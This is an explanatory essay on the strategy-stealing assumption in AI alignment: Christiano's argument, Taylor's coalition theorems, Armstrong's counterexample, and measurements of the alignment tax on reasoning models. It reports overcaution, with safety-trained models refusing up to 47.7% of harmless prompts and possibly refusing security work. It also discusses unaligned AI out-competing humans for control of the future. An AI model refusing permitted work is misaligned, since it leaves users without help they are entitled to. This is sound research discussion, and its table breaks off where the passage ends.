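# The strategy-stealing assumption and the demand that aligned AI stay competitive

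## What the assumption claims and why it asks for competitive alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to carry out the wishes of the people they act for. An unaligned AI pursues goals that those people do not share. The strategy-stealing assumption is the premise that people with aligned AI can shape the long-run future about as well as an unaligned AI with the same resources. This premise appears in arguments about how good a solution to the alignment problem has to be. If it is right, people who start with most of the world's resources can expect to keep control of most of the future, provided that aligning their AI puts them at little disadvantage.

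The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) and introduced it with a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation, to things humans like. The argument is by symmetry. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resource share as the AI. If each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and the 99 groups together should hold 99% of it. Jessica Taylor had already argued for this conclusion, with theorems about coalitions. A 99% expected share could mean a peaceful division in which the AI keeps 1% of the universe, or a contest that humans have a 99% chance of winning outright and a 1% chance of losing outright.

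The case also assumes a lot about how the world reached that point. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah wrote that he was a little confused about how humans would come to hold 99% of the resources against an unaligned AI. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AIs anyway, and he expected the unaligned AIs to get most of the resources in those scenarios. The 99-to-1 split fits a world in which many developers improve AI gradually, people have mostly solved alignment, and a few unaligned AIs appear through accident or malice. Christiano does expect many developers to have advanced AI. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said that early developers of powerful AI will more likely be working in a world already full of AIs almost as good, which leaves them little breathing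 room.

### The statement and the reasons for it

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence over that future. Flexible influence is power over the future that its holders can decide how to use later, such as money, computing power and political standing.

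The influence has to be flexible because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can commit resources to it at any time. People who are still undecided need assets that will be useful whatever they decide. If they could keep pace with the AI only by committing now to a simple goal, they might match its growth and still lose most of what they would have cared about.

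Christiano's argument that the assumption is plausible starts from the claim that long-term outcomes depend, roughly, on how much influence different preferences have and which outcomes are possible at all. Present decisions hardly change what is possible, since that depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Colonizing space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but he thinks the effect is small, because astronomical events take billions of years and human decisions shift the timeline by decades. He also expects agents with diverse preferences to eventually approach efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes that cannot be changed to everyone's benefit. Extinction aside, the relative influence of different preferences then determines which efficient outcome the world gets.

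The step about efficiency is the weakest of these. Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits for two of the ways the assumption might fail, replied that the step amounts to an assumption that coordination is easy in the long run, when it could well be hard. Christiano calls the step "not obvious" and mentions bargaining failures. If agents waste resources in conflict, the total is no longer fixed, and comparing their shares leaves out what everyone lost.

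The rest of the case concerns resources. Much of the influence that people's preferences have today comes from their money and other resources, and plans for gathering resources look easy to copy. An aligned AI can follow the same money-making plan as an unaligned one and put the proceeds into a different bank account.

Other plans are harder to copy. Someone might gain by working preferentially with people who share their values. Anyone whose values are just as common can do the same, but a person with rare values has few potential partners. So a minority cannot always copy a majority's strategies, even though the majority can copy the minority's. In the 99-to-1 case this favours the humans, but only to the extent that they share values, since ninety-nine factions with nothing in common would each be as small as the AI. Christiano also imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever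 manoeuvre advances one set of values and has no counterpart for any other. To counter this, the group as a whole would have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and he is unsure whether even that would be enough. He concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption, and treats it as a plausible default to hold while looking for ways it could fail.

### What "stealing" means

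The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetric two-player games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. The proof requires only that the strategy exists and that the first player could also use it, not that the first player learns it by spying on the second.

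Wei Dai worried about cryptic strategies, which an aligned AI could not observe or could not understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI can "steal" a strategy without watching its rival, by using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find it. An equally good search should find an equally good plan. Wei Dai suggested the name "strategy matching", which would probably be better.

He then argued that a search for plans needs a target. The unaligned AI plans toward a definite final goal, and the aligned AI has no such goal, so it cannot run exactly the same procedure. Christiano agreed that it would not. He said the aligned AI looks for a plan that is good for its user, and even if it understands nothing about the user, it should do no worse than an AI told to find a plan useful for many different long-term goals. He said the assumption is exactly that good plans for long-term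 impact translate into good plans for flexible influence.

Wei Dai was not satisfied. His objection concerned corrigible AI, which leaves its principals informed, in control and able to correct it. If such an AI depends on a human to judge which resources are worth having, it seems bound to lose to an AI that plans far ahead with superhuman skill. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might see that his opponent was taking the better board positions, but he could do nothing about it unless he handed every move to an AI of his own that plays directly to win.

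Christiano replied that he means broad wishes, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." He also means preferences-on-reflection, which are what a person would want after thinking long and well, rather than what they say they want now. On this reading, the chess player hands over the moves but keeps control of what the winnings are for. That seems a fair answer to the example, but it moves the difficulty to training the AI, which must now plan freely about means while staying under its principals' control. Christiano accepts that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and he says the main way people are likely to fail is by building AI that isn't.

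### A premise, a research goal and three claims

To Wei Dai, the word "assumption" suggested a proposition that one takes as true and draws conclusions from, but Christiano seemed to be proposing that researchers work to make the proposition true. Wei Dai thought this was good advice only if making the assumption true is not too difficult and people would then get most of what they want. Otherwise, it would make more sense to work on something else, such as gaining an advantage large enough to prevent any unaligned AI from arising, or getting the world's governments to coordinate on preventing it.

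Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise. He wanted to defend an alignment scheme by arguing that, under a strategy-stealing assumption, the resulting AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. He agreed that the research goal deserved a separate name but had none to offer. Here, "the assumption" means the premise, and making it true is a separate, optional goal.

Wei Dai noticed a further slide in that reply. Capturing a similar amount of flexible influence is one thing, and an acceptable outcome is another. The full argument, from 99% of resources to a good future, in fact needs three claims:

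- People can align an AI at little cost to its capability.
- Groups with equal resources and equally capable AI end up with equal flexible influence.
- A share of influence in proportion to resources is a good outcome for humans.

Christiano's definition covers the claims about cost and influence, since he counts a failure to align AI as a failure of the assumption. It does not cover the claim about a good outcome, which can be false even if the other two are true. For example, Wei Dai suggested that some highly consequential decisions may have to be made early, measured by how much computation an agent has done rather than by clock time. Humans who put off these decisions while competing for resources could secure their 99% but be too late to make them.

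### Why the cost has to be small

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost capability of an aligned AI compared with the best unaligned AI that could be built with the same resources. An alignment method is competitive if its tax is small enough that its users do not lose out to rivals who skip it. The symmetry argument depends on a competitive method, because a human group with a weaker AI is no longer equal to the unaligned AI it is supposed to match.

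In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave an example of where a tax might come from. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The human can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse whatever they do not understand. Always refusing is a tax because the human gives up many things the AI could have done.

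Christiano said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If property were perfectly secure, careful people could opt out and develop AI slowly on their own land. He added that impatience would still leave a problem perhaps a third as large, since most people want nicer things next year. But most resources in the universe are unclaimed, and whoever advances faster claims more of them, even without violence. Developers currently face a trade-off between the most effective AI and AI that is robustly beneficial, and he expected competition to push them far toward effectiveness. He saw two remedies. Developers could all agree to build the beneficial kind, or researchers could find methods that remove the trade-off. The demand for competitive alignment is a demand for such methods.

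A large early lead can absorb a heavy one-time loss from alignment, but not a modest lag in growth that compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that humans hold 99 units of resources and the AI holds 1. If alignment permanently halves what humans get from their initial resources, their 99 units count as 49.5, which is still about 98% of the total. Suppose instead that alignment slows growth, so that the humans' resources grow by 5% a year and the AI's by 10%. The two sides are then equal after about 99 years, and the humans fall behind after that.

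The assumption also makes alignment easier because aligned AI only has to be as good as its unaligned rivals, not better, even though humans do not know what they want. Christiano calls this lowering the goalposts: an AI need only be compatible with strategy-stealing. Nobody has to write down human values or build an AI that can work them out and optimize for them. Instead, an AI can get its principals into a good position to influence the world and ask them later what to do with it. Christiano thinks that estimating values and then optimizing the estimate would be much worse, and the lowered goalposts are an important part of why he thinks alignment is solvable. The AI does not need to know what is good in the long run, but aligning it must still not make it much less competitive.

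Christiano's candidate for a method of this kind is iterated amplification, which he described to 80,000 Hours. Training starts with a weak AI and a human overseer who is smarter than it. As the AI approaches human ability, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, which makes the human a more competent overseer for the next stage. This cycle repeats until copies of the AI do most of the overseeing and the human does very little. Christiano hopes that each stage preserves alignment and that the overseer always stays smarter than the AI in training. When he writes about strategy-stealing, he has in mind an AI trained this way. It learns from an overseer whose judgments about which resources are worth having should reflect everything an unaligned AI would know on the subject.

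### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano lists eleven cases where the assumption could fail, and he thinks the most important is failing to align AI at all. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced most of the cases to three sources: influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others, the contest is not zero-sum, and humans care about more than long-term influence.

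| | Christiano's name for the case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alignment | People can build smart AI but cannot align it |
| 2 | Value drift over generations | Later generations hold different values |
| 3 | Other alignment problems | Institutions further agendas of their own |
| 4 | Human fragility | Humans need living bodies and working ecosystems |
| 5 | Persuasion as fragility | Manipulators change what the AI's principals want |
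| 6 | Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue people into |
| 7 | Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy the world |
| 8 | Recklessness | Some agents take risks that cautious agents refuse |
| 9 | Short-term unity and coordination | AIs with explicit goals unite more easily than humans |
| 10 | Weird stuff with simulations | Influence may also run through simulated civilizations |
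| 11 | Other preferences | Humans spend resources on things besides the long-term future |

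## Checking the argument from symmetry

The symmetry argument rests on an old proof about board games, which gave the assumption its name, and on two theorems about coalitions that Jessica Taylor posted in January 2017. The case of humans with 99% of resources against an AI with 1% relies mainly on the theorems. The proof and the theorems are sound, but they require conditions that a real contest over the future may not meet.

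### Hex, Go and chess

John Nash devised the strategy-stealing argument in the 1940s for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy. If the strategy ever called for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player would place a stone somewhere else and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win as well. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy, and that player is the first.

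This proof doesn't show what the winning strategy is. In 2019 Greg Bodwin and Ofer Grossman showed that, for two kinds of game where such arguments work, finding a winning strategy is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast method for it. This matters for Christiano's reply to Wei Dai that an aligned AI can find its rival's plan by an equally good search. Because the proof doesn't help with the search, the aligned AI does have to be as good at searching as its rival.

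The argument does not carry over to Go as it is now played, because the game is not symmetric. Players may pass, so on an empty board with no compensation points, the first player could take over any winning strategy of the second player by passing. But since the 1930s the second player has typically received compensation points, known as komi. A first player who passes moves second but still doesn't get komi, so the stolen strategy may no longer win. An alignment tax would handicap humans in much the same way, whatever moves they made.

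In chess, an extra move can hurt. In a position called zugzwang, the player to move would rather pass, but the rules don't allow it. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1950 that if passing were allowed, the first player would have at least a draw. That player could make a winning move if there was one and otherwise pass, leaving the opponent in the same position with no winning move either. Under the actual rules, nobody knows whether White can force a win. Money is like chess with passing, because its owner can leave it unspent, while an asset that its owner must keep defending is more like real chess.

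Even in Hex, the strategy-stealing proof shows only that the first player's position is no worse than the second's. It covers two players who take turns until one of them wins everything, whereas the 99-to-1 case involves many groups and winnings they can divide.

### Taylor's theorems

In Taylor's game, each of n players chooses one action from the same list. Each player's share of the winnings depends on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, X, which the players may not know. Taylor calls this a unit-sum game because no share is negative and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if, whenever two players trade actions, they also trade shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

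A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over its members' combined actions, so they can act at random and still coordinate. In the running example, each player stands for 1% of the world's resources, so humans are 99 of the players and the unaligned AI is the remaining one.

Her Theorem 2 is the one that supports proportional shares. Let k be a whole number greater than 1. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the policies of everyone outside it, it has a policy that wins at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X turns out to be. The proof is short:

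1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single rival. This rival has at most 1/k of the players.
2. Divide the coalition into k − 1 groups, each the same size as the rival. There are always enough players for this. Any who are left over can do whatever they like.
3. Let each group draw its actions at random from the rival's own policy, independently of the other groups.
4. The rival and the k − 1 groups now behave alike. By symmetry, all k of them have the same expected share, for every value of X.
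5. These k equal shares add up to at most one, so the rival gets at most 1/k and the coalition gets the rest.

Taylor wanted to know how agents could gain power without a good prior estimate of what the world is like. Suppose either energy or computing hardware will turn out to be the scarce resource, and the AI knows which but humans do not. Humans who copy the AI's policy will pursue the right resource without knowing why it is right.

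In the 99-to-1 case, k is 100. Each human player copies the AI, every player expects 1/100 of the winnings, and humans expect 99% in total. Other sizes don't divide evenly. A coalition of 70% can form two copies of a rival with 30%, leaving 10% of the players over. The guarantee is then two thirds, slightly less than the coalition's size. The 98.5% row below is an illustrative addition.

| Coalition | Rival | Copies of the rival | Left over | Guaranteed share |
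|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | none | 99% |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 65 | 1% | 98.48% |
| 70% | 30% | 2 | 10% | two thirds |
| 60% | 40% | 1 | 20% | one half |

There are always fewer leftover players than players on the rival's side, so the leftover players matter less as the rival gets smaller. If the rival has about 1% of the resources, the gap between the guarantee and a proportional share is negligible.

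Copying guarantees a majority a minimum share, but in some games a majority can do far better. Taylor shows (Theorem 1) that for any number of players, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any majority can expect to win arbitrarily close to all the winnings. For example, each player names a number from 1 to 100, and the players who named the most popular number split the winnings equally. If the members of a majority secretly agree on a number drawn at random, it is bound to be the most popular, and each outsider has a one in a hundred chance of naming it. Even a bare majority can therefore expect at least 99% of the winnings, and a longer list of numbers would bring its share closer to 100%.

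No general method of play can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share, because in this game the majority can shut it out almost completely. If unaligned AI ever held most of the resources, Taylor's theorems would guarantee humans nothing. A human majority could also look for ways to shut out the AI instead of matching it, but the strategy-stealing assumption does not depend on that.

Taylor noticed that a majority's advantage of this kind depends on secrecy. All its members have to know the number, and she thought a small coalition would probably find it easier to spy on a large one than the other way round. If the number leaks, the outsiders name it too, and everyone gets an equal share. Copying doesn't have this weakness, because each group in Theorem 2 has to coordinate only as many players as the rival does, and the groups don't need to share secrets with each other. So the human groups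 can act separately, as long as each is as well organized as the AI and loses nothing by being no larger than it.

### A majority that loses

On 26 January 2017, three days after Taylor's post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that a majority coalition can lose a symmetric game in which gains and losses cancel out. A reader with the username cousin_it suggested a simpler example than his original, and Armstrong rewrote his post around it.

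Five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the more common colour pay 1 each, and those who choose the less common colour split the money equally. Two players agree that one will choose red and the other blue. The other three form a coalition against them and may look at the pair's choices before making their own.

If the three all choose blue, there are four blue players and one red. The three lose 3 in total. The pair's red player gains 4 and its blue player loses 1, so the pair gains 3. The three do better if two of them choose blue and one chooses red. There are then three blue players, who lose 1 each, and two red players, who gain 1.5 each. The group of three ends up with −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the pair with −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. Swapping the colours gives the same totals, so the group of three loses at least 0.5 whatever it does.

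To turn this into one of Taylor's unit-sum games, we add 1 to each player's result and divide by 5. The three players, who make up 60% of the total, then get at best (3 − 0.5)/5 = 0.5, or 50% of the shares. Theorem 2 guarantees a coalition of that size exactly one half, and this game shows that no theorem covering all such games could guarantee more.

The loss comes from the player left over. When the three split up, two of them in effect copy the pair and together gain 0.5, as the pair does. The third has nobody to team up with and loses 1 whichever colour they choose. Armstrong noted that two members of the coalition could form a pair and leave the third to bear the whole loss. The theorem treats a coalition as a unit and does not account for that temptation.

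One commenter objected that the three lose because they are an odd number, not because they are a majority. With seven players and two colours, a coalition of four can choose two of each and beat the other three. The objection is right about the cause, and it makes the result less alarming because size itself doesn't hurt a coalition in these games. A coalition loses when it can't divide evenly into copies of its rival.

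Armstrong extended the example to coalitions of other sizes. Suppose the minority has m members, who each choose a different one of the m available colours, and the majority has q groups of m players, with r players left over. If the majority plays as well as it can, the minority still gains r/(q + 1) in total. After the same kind of rescaling, the minority's share is exactly 1/(q + 1), the most that Theorem 2 allows. The guarantee is therefore exact at every size. For example, a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can be held to one half. A coalition with 99 players out of 100 loses nothing, because it has no players left over.

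### What the proof needs from the world

Humans in the 99-to-1 case thus have little to worry about from the coalition arithmetic, but the conditions behind it are more doubtful. Theorem 2 requires a symmetric game, a fixed total, simultaneous action, knowledge of the rival's policy, and actions that work equally well for whoever takes them.

Christiano makes only a modest claim for symmetry. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* he writes that "if you squint kinda hard" you can model the struggle to influence the future as a game that is symmetric in some notion of power. An obvious difficulty for this model is that attack and defence can require different work. An attacker who wants to take over a computer's operating system looks for a flaw to exploit. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, set out to protect theirs by proving mathematically that it was free of whole classes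 of flaws. A defender who only copied the attacker's search might learn how to attack other systems, but would leave their own unprotected. Perhaps both kinds of work take largely the same skills, but that needs a separate argument.

The proof uses the fixed total in its last step, where limiting the rival to 1/k leaves everything else for the coalition. Without a fixed total, the rest of the proof still works, so 99 human groups that copy the AI would still get 99 times as much as the AI does. But their 99% share could amount to very little. If the AI's policy is to burn resources in order to grab more of them, 99 copies will burn a great deal.

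Taylor's players also act at the same moment, whereas people and AIs would respond to each other over many years. In Go, there is a strategy called mirror go, in which the second player answers each move with the diagonally opposite one. A good opponent can beat it, for instance by winning control of the centre of the board, which has no opposite point. A human group that waits to see what the AI does and then copies it has a similar problem, because it arrives second at anything that only one side can hold. Taylor's coalition avoids this delay by copying the rival's policy instead of waiting for its action.

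To do that, it has to know the policy. Christiano's suggestion of an equally good search is a way to avoid spying, but it adds an assumption to the theorem. Game theory offers another way when the rival is a single player. In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) studied symmetric games in which all the other players form a coalition against player 1. They distinguished three values of such a game: one for a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same strategy and nobody can gain by switching alone, one for coalitions whose members communicate partly, and one for coalitions whose members communicate fully.

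In a unit-sum game, if the 99 human groups all play the equilibrium, the AI cannot expect more than 1/100 whatever it does, so humans can secure a proportional split without knowing its policy. But working out the equilibrium requires estimating how likely each value of X is. If the AI knows X and humans don't, it may be able to get more than 1/100. Humans can make up for ignorance about the world by knowing how the AI plays, or the reverse, but they have no mathematical guarantee if they know neither.

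Taylor called the last condition a major problem. In reality, the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location, and an action that suits one agent may be useless to another. The game that cousin_it suggested before the colour game illustrates this. Five people each pick a mate, and anyone who is not in a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. Armstrong pointed out that this game was not symmetric by his definition, because its actions refer to particular players. Suppose players 1 and 2 pick each other. If player 3 copies player 2's action exactly, player 3 picks player 1 and ends up without a pair. Player 3 should have copied the idea of agreeing on a partner, which requires understanding the purpose of the action.

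Taylor proposed treating actions in her game as ways of turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. She added that it is not obvious how to interpret another agent's policy this way in order to copy it, and she left the problem open. Adapting a plan to one's own circumstances is trivial if the plan is to make money, but harder if it depends on allies or institutions.

### How much support the theorems give

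*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written in a training program for alignment researchers under the mentorship of Evan Hubinger, concludes that the mathematics supports Christiano's model only weakly. Strictly speaking, the strategy-stealing argument for two-player games does not apply, because the contest over the future is not a two-player, turn-based game. The author considered the lack of turns a minor problem and thought that some of the arguments would probably extend to games with many players or continuous time. Taylor's theorems are closer to Christiano's model, but Theorem 1 concerns a very particular kind of game, and Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies.

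The complaint about Theorem 1 seems misplaced. Taylor used it to show that minorities have no general guarantee, and one example is enough for that. The complaint about Theorem 2 is fair, although the 99-to-1 case meets the size condition by stipulation. The complaint still applies to the need to know the rival's strategy and to the other conditions in Taylor's definition of the game.

The author went further and judged it "basically impossible" to make the assumption true in practice, because most of the conditions do not hold even approximately in many commonly imagined scenarios for the arrival of advanced AI. The weakness of the theorems does not establish this separate claim, since equal resources could bring roughly equal influence for reasons unrelated to Taylor's proof. For example, the post itself notes that success in a game often depends on controlling a single resource, and if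 a strong policy for acquiring that resource is easy to find, nobody needs to steal a strategy. Christiano's own case is similar, since he relies on plans for gathering resources, which look easy to copy. His case works only if the humans' AI can carry out those plans about as well as the unaligned AI can.

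## Measuring what alignment costs

A figure for the alignment tax, such as "5%", means little unless the reader knows which unaligned system is the comparison, what the unit is, and whether the tax is one-time or recurring.

### The rival and the unit

For the 99-to-1 case, the proper comparison is with the best unaligned AI that someone could build from the same resources. Published measurements mostly use a more convenient baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus the same model's score after safety training. A real rival's developers would use the data, computing time and staff that safety training takes to make the pretrained model more capable, so a before-and-after comparison can understate the tax. It can also overstate the tax if the researchers used a clumsy method and a better one would have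 reduced the model's capabilities less.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)), where J is a model's expected score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training, and θ is the model afterwards. A model that reasons better after safety training therefore has a tax of zero, whereas the plain difference, J(θ₀) − J(θ), would give it a negative tax.

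The burden of alignment can be measured in compute, delay, lost performance or refused tasks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) distinguishes three measures: the number of distinct failures found by a fixed search, the training data or compute needed to bring the failure rate below a target, and the capability a model loses in reaching that target. The lost capability can be expressed as a drop in test scores or as the equivalent amount of training compute. Canale uses "alignment tax" only for lost capability, measured at a fixed level of safety. Otherwise, a developer could reduce the tax by doing less alignment.

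Evaluators should count refusals separately, because a model may do as well as ever on a mathematics exam and still refuse a tenth of the legitimate tasks its owner gives it. For the strategy-stealing argument, how much a refusal matters depends on whether the task would have won flexible influence. Refusing most computer security work could make a model much less competitive in this sense, whereas refusing to write insults has almost no effect.

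### Paying once and paying continually

The timing of the setback from alignment can matter more than its size. Suppose humans have 99 units of resources and the AI has 1, everyone's resources double every year, and alignment delays the humans once, by four months. The humans' 99 units then count as 99/2^(1/3), or about 78.6, against the AI's 1. Humans hold about 98.7% of the total and keep that share.

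Suppose instead that alignment slows the humans' growth to 90% a year while the AI's resources grow by 100%. After one year the humans hold about 98.9%, more than they would with the single delay. After four and a half years their share is the same in both cases, and after about 90 years the AI has as much as they do. If the same percentages apply to each month instead of each year, the AI catches up in about 90 months, or seven and a half years.

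A delay can also recur. If every new generation of AI needs its own alignment work, humans might need sixteen months for each step that takes the AI twelve. Their resources then double every sixteen months, and the AI catches up after about 27 years. So a developer who reports a four-month delay omits the most important fact unless they also say whether the next model will start four months behind or eight.

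We can convert lost capability into time if we know how fast capability is rising. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. At that rate, an aligned model that scores 5 points lower than its rival is about four months behind. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year, which makes the lag slightly longer. Both lags are close to the one Epoch gave in May 2026 for open models relative to the frontier.

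The conversion assumes that the gap stays at 5 points as the frontier advances. If the gap widens with each generation, the disadvantage compounds. The method also cannot be applied directly to the losses most researchers report, because index points are not percentage points on an exam.

### Whether people can build it, and whether it is any good

Hubinger (2020) split competitiveness into two parts in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Training competitiveness means that teams with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing the whole lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for, such as filling its economic niches.

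Hubinger applied both tests to a version of iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. He thought the training would probably be competitive for highly cognitive tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Training could also become too expensive if the overseer's checks rarely found the model free of deception. The method tends toward what an enormous tree of humans consulting one another could work out, so the system should be capable enough if people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some problems need flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, the system will fall short even if its training is competitive.

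He also pointed out that a method's cost should be compared only with that of rivals that could produce powerful AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, can cost much more than training a language model on text, but that difference is irrelevant if training on text alone never produces powerful AI.

Hubinger's standard for training is lenient in one respect, because it assumes the team has a lead. A team can absorb a five-month delay if it is six months ahead of its rivals, but not if it is level with them.

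In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) later described the first part as implementation competitiveness. A method fails this test if it is significantly harder to carry out than competing alternatives, for example because it needs more compute or data. They also restated performance competitiveness as the ability to compete with other AI systems that might exist. This second definition suits the strategy-stealing argument better because it compares the system with its rivals instead of a list of uses. They present both as parts of the same requirement, that a method should not impose too much of an alignment tax.

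The tax on their own proposal depends on how capable the model is. They would use language models only to predict what humans would write, never what another AI would write. They hope the tax will be small up to the level of what highly capable people could accomplish together under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Above that level, the method no longer produces aligned models, so the tax is total. They are counting on the first models that transform the world to fall below that level and to help align the next ones.

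Their method might also need tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, which would add to its overhead. They reply that every other safe approach would need the same tools. That is a fair defence when comparing safe approaches, but the relevant comparison here is with unaligned AI, whose developers may not use those tools.

### What safety training has cost so far

The first measured losses came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. As Canale recounts, OpenAI's InstructGPT did worse on some public language tests after this training, and mixing in ordinary pretraining updates greatly reduced the loss. In 2022 Anthropic found that RLHF reduced the capability of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but improved models with 13 and 52 billion on tests that gave them no worked examples.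 *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes a study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, merging models worked best, though a slight loss remained.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, reopened the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. Training on short, immediate refusals cut its average accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA) from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary model from which other researchers had made the reasoning model. Training on refusals with longer reasoning left accuracy at 56.3% but was much less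 effective at preventing harmful answers. The share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 30.8%, compared with 0.8% after training on the short refusals.

Training took about ten minutes with the short refusals and fifteen with the longer ones, on eight chips. This is about as competitive as alignment could be by Hubinger's first test, but the short refusals failed his second test badly. Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when a model is trained for them in sequence.

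Later work makes "unavoidable" look too strong. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from training a model on text that another model had written in a different style. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rephrase the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rephrased versions. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on three sets of original examples lowered that to 18.5%, 40.7% and 21.1%, while training on the rephrased sets lowered it only to 48.7%, 44.1% and 42.3%. Rephrasing left the model about as safe in two of the three cases and slightly less safe in the other. Style therefore accounts for much of the loss, but even with rephrasing the model scored 9 to 16 points lower than before safety training.

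Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, restricted how much of the model safety training could change. Their technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and adds a small correction with few degrees of freedom. Earlier work had suggested that refusal depends on only a few directions inside a model, whereas ordinary training disturbs many more. The restricted training made models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the originals. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's in coding, and others rose. The technique worked less well on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Their theory predicts this, because a small correction should do least harm to abilities spread over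 many dimensions.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) got still better results with reinforcement learning in *Beyond SFT*. They rewarded two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for safe responses, without giving them example answers to copy. The smaller model became much safer and improved on all four reasoning tests, for example from 46.3% to 49.5% on AIME24. The larger one lost about a point on GPQA, stayed level on MATH500 and gained on the two competition tests.

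Jia and colleagues also tried ordinary training on STAR-1, a set of examples that Xie and colleagues had used, and found a much smaller loss. Xie and colleagues reported that STAR-1 in its original form lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 17 points on average. Jia and colleagues reported that it lowered a different 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.7 points on GPQA and hardly changed its scores on the other tests. Xie and colleagues changed the weights ten times faster at each step and limited each answer to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), while Jia and colleagues allowed 32,000. The model that Jia and colleagues used also descends from the same DeepSeek system as the examples. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but the tax evidently depends on the whole training recipe and not on "safety training" in general.

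Sun and colleagues tried to design a training method that avoids the alignment tax. At each step, the method computes one weight change to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would worsen reasoning. For small steps, this guarantees that the safety change doesn't lower the reasoning score, and they prove a bound on the reasoning loss that accumulates because real steps are not infinitely small. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the average score across mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed within about 1.5 points of its starting value.

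The averages hide changes in individual scores. The 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7% while its general knowledge improved. More importantly, part of the alignment tax appeared as refusals, which the reasoning average doesn't measure. The original 7-billion model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that look superficially dangerous. After safety training it refused 47.7%, and after further training against needless refusals it still refused 22.3%. The good reasoning average seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since the two sets of results report identical safety scores. These prompts are meant to be tricky, so the refusal rate for everyday work would be lower.

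| Study | Parameters | Safety training | Reasoning average before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
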